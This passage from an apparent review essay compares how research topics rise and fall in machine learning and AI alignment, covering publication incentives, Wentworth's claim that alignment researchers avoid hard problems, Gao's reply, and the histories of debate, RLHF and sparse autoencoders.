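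Careers also affect how researchers present their results. In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and using words misleadingly. They suggested that these habits might result from the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards for attention and publication counts.

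The second habit can keep a topic alive after it has stopped producing real gains. It affected research on both architecture search and GANs.

Researchers may also write papers on topics they privately consider overrated. According to a post on an alignment forum, the audience at an informal debate at AAAI in 2019 voted against AI research continuing to focus mostly on machine learning, although most papers at the conference were about it. Someone suggested, to laughter, that people wrote such papers because those were what got accepted. Publication records can't show whether researchers think a topic is overrated, and the vote is only weak evidence that they do, since the voters may not have written the papers.

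Alignment could have worse incentives in some respects. Another forum commenter predicted that alignment researchers would repeat machine learning's mistakes, because without agreed standards people can gain status by announcing new directions, inventing terms and pleasing respected insiders. That would speed up turnover, at least in the names of topics. But the same commenter thought that researchers who believe the problem is extremely important might hesitate to publish just to advance their careers. The many new agendas in the annual review aren't conclusive evidence of worse incentives, because they have other explanations too.

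### Do alignment researchers avoid the hard problems?

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, claimed that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, like a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He mostly took this as given and tried to explain how it came about.

His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she correctly realises she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, gets some small, tangible results, and keeps going with his funders' support. Funders can easily see whether Bob has produced results, but not whether they will help anyone survive.

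Selection of this kind can change a field quickly. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second get results, and everyone else leaves. After two years, one person is still working on the hard problem and 36 on the easy one. The easy problem then has 97 percent of the remaining researchers, whether or not the problem is important. Wentworth acknowledges that under this model the easy problems might be the right ones.

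He adds that newcomers often flinch when they see no way to start on a hard problem, and then find reasons to study an easier one. This claim is very difficult to test because he treats any reasons they give as rationalisations. He recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. One later reviewer replied that much of what he criticised was people sensibly prioritising problems they could solve, and that he was wrong about the technical background of some newcomers.

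Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, answered by comparing the situation to language research, where older specialists had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matchers that ignored meaning and so made no progress on real understanding. Gao thought this view was reasonable at the time but became much harder to defend as the networks improved. Work that doesn't seem to address the central problem can still turn out to be a step towards solving it. He also estimated that at least 90 percent of NeurIPS papers do nothing to advance general AI, though the field progresses alarmingly fast.

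Wentworth replied that his complaint was about which alignment work became popular, not how much of it was bad. Gao pointed out that important work on language models had been unpopular too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and the best-known early paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed. The two agreed more than expected about interpretability. Wentworth said it might be on track to handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as he expected, so their dispute about interpretability was partly about how much time researchers would have.

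The cases give each side some support. Agent foundations was hard, progressed slowly and lost its main employer, as the selection model predicts. Sparse autoencoders produced millions of features and steadily better reconstruction scores before anyone had shown they were useful. But DeepMind's team stopped basic research on sparse autoencoders when they failed a practical test, although the team could have continued to produce tangible results.

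Debate fits Wentworth's account worst, even though he uses it as his example of the easy option. Barnes and Christiano found a deep obstacle, described it and moved on, as Alice does in his story. Other researchers later returned to the obstacle and proved theorems about it.

Machine learning researchers also choose problems where results are easy to get or measure. Many studied architecture search in a space where nearly every design was good, and many studied robustness to pixel changes within a precise limit because it was easy to measure. The selection model assumes only that funders or reviewers can see results more easily than they can judge value, so it should apply in both fields.

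The history of capsule networks supports Gao's reply. Hinton tried to address a central problem directly, but simpler networks still did better on most of the tests. However, Gao's comparison relies on hindsight, since for every shallow-looking method that succeeded, there may be many that really were shallow. Language models' success on tasks that people could check also answered their critics, but alignment researchers may not get such clear evidence before they need it.

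### How separate are the fields?

The two fields share people, conferences and models, so they are harder to compare than independent fields would be. Carlini attacked image defences and later advised alignment researchers. Steinhardt, who helped criticise machine learning's publishing habits, leads a research group that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts as part of AI safety.

Debate is the alignment topic most closely connected to language model development. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes in *What just happened?* how alignment researchers helped develop today's language models. Around 2018, Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for overseeing systems that outperform people, and debate was Irving's. Their engineering work after that was largely on RLHF, and it led to InstructGPT, whose techniques OpenAI used in ChatGPT. Irving helped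 start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, in 2020, and then led work on Sparrow, which DeepMind trained with RLHF.

During debate's quiet years, one of its inventors was helping to build the kind of model that later made it possible to test debate in prose. That person's work, along with outside progress in machine learning, connected the pause to the return.

Ngo goes further and argues that the distinction between alignment research and work on making AI more capable has lost most of its meaning. He thinks many researchers used safety as a rationalisation for work they wanted to do anyway. His account is openly accusatory and often relies on his own memories and impressions of his colleagues' motives, which outsiders can't check. Ngo also disputes Christiano's argument that RLHF mattered much less to ChatGPT's success than critics suppose. He writes that the better oversight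 methods meant to follow RLHF never really came. That claim is too strong, given the debate protocols and experiments since 2023, although no one has shown that the protocols work for systems far more capable than their judges.

Another of his criticisms, quoted in *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, is that alignment researchers gave up some clarity for "conformity to the ML ontology", meaning machine learning's way of describing the subject. There is a practical argument for conforming. An alignment researcher wrote on a forum that the field is so small that it should study whichever approach dominates machine learning, and be ready to switch if another replaces it. Anyone who follows this advice will drop some topics because machine learning did, even if the alignment work on them was going well.

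The two fields also share conferences. Roytburg and Miller found that 2,874 of 102,329 papers (2.8 percent) at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 were purely about safety. These papers went through many of the same reviewing systems as the rest of machine learning. Roytburg and Miller also found that safety researchers rarely collaborate with AI ethics researchers, but they didn't measure how often safety researchers work with other machine learning researchers, so their study can't show how separate the two fields are.

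The rise of large language models affected at least five of the seven topics. It shifted much adversarial robustness research toward jailbreaks, gave sparse autoencoders their main use, and made debate between AI systems practical. Transformers, the architecture behind these models, left less for architecture search to design. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also alarmed some MIRI staff shortly before MIRI changed course. The seven cases are therefore not fully independent evidence, and topics in both fields may have changed at similar times because of the same event.
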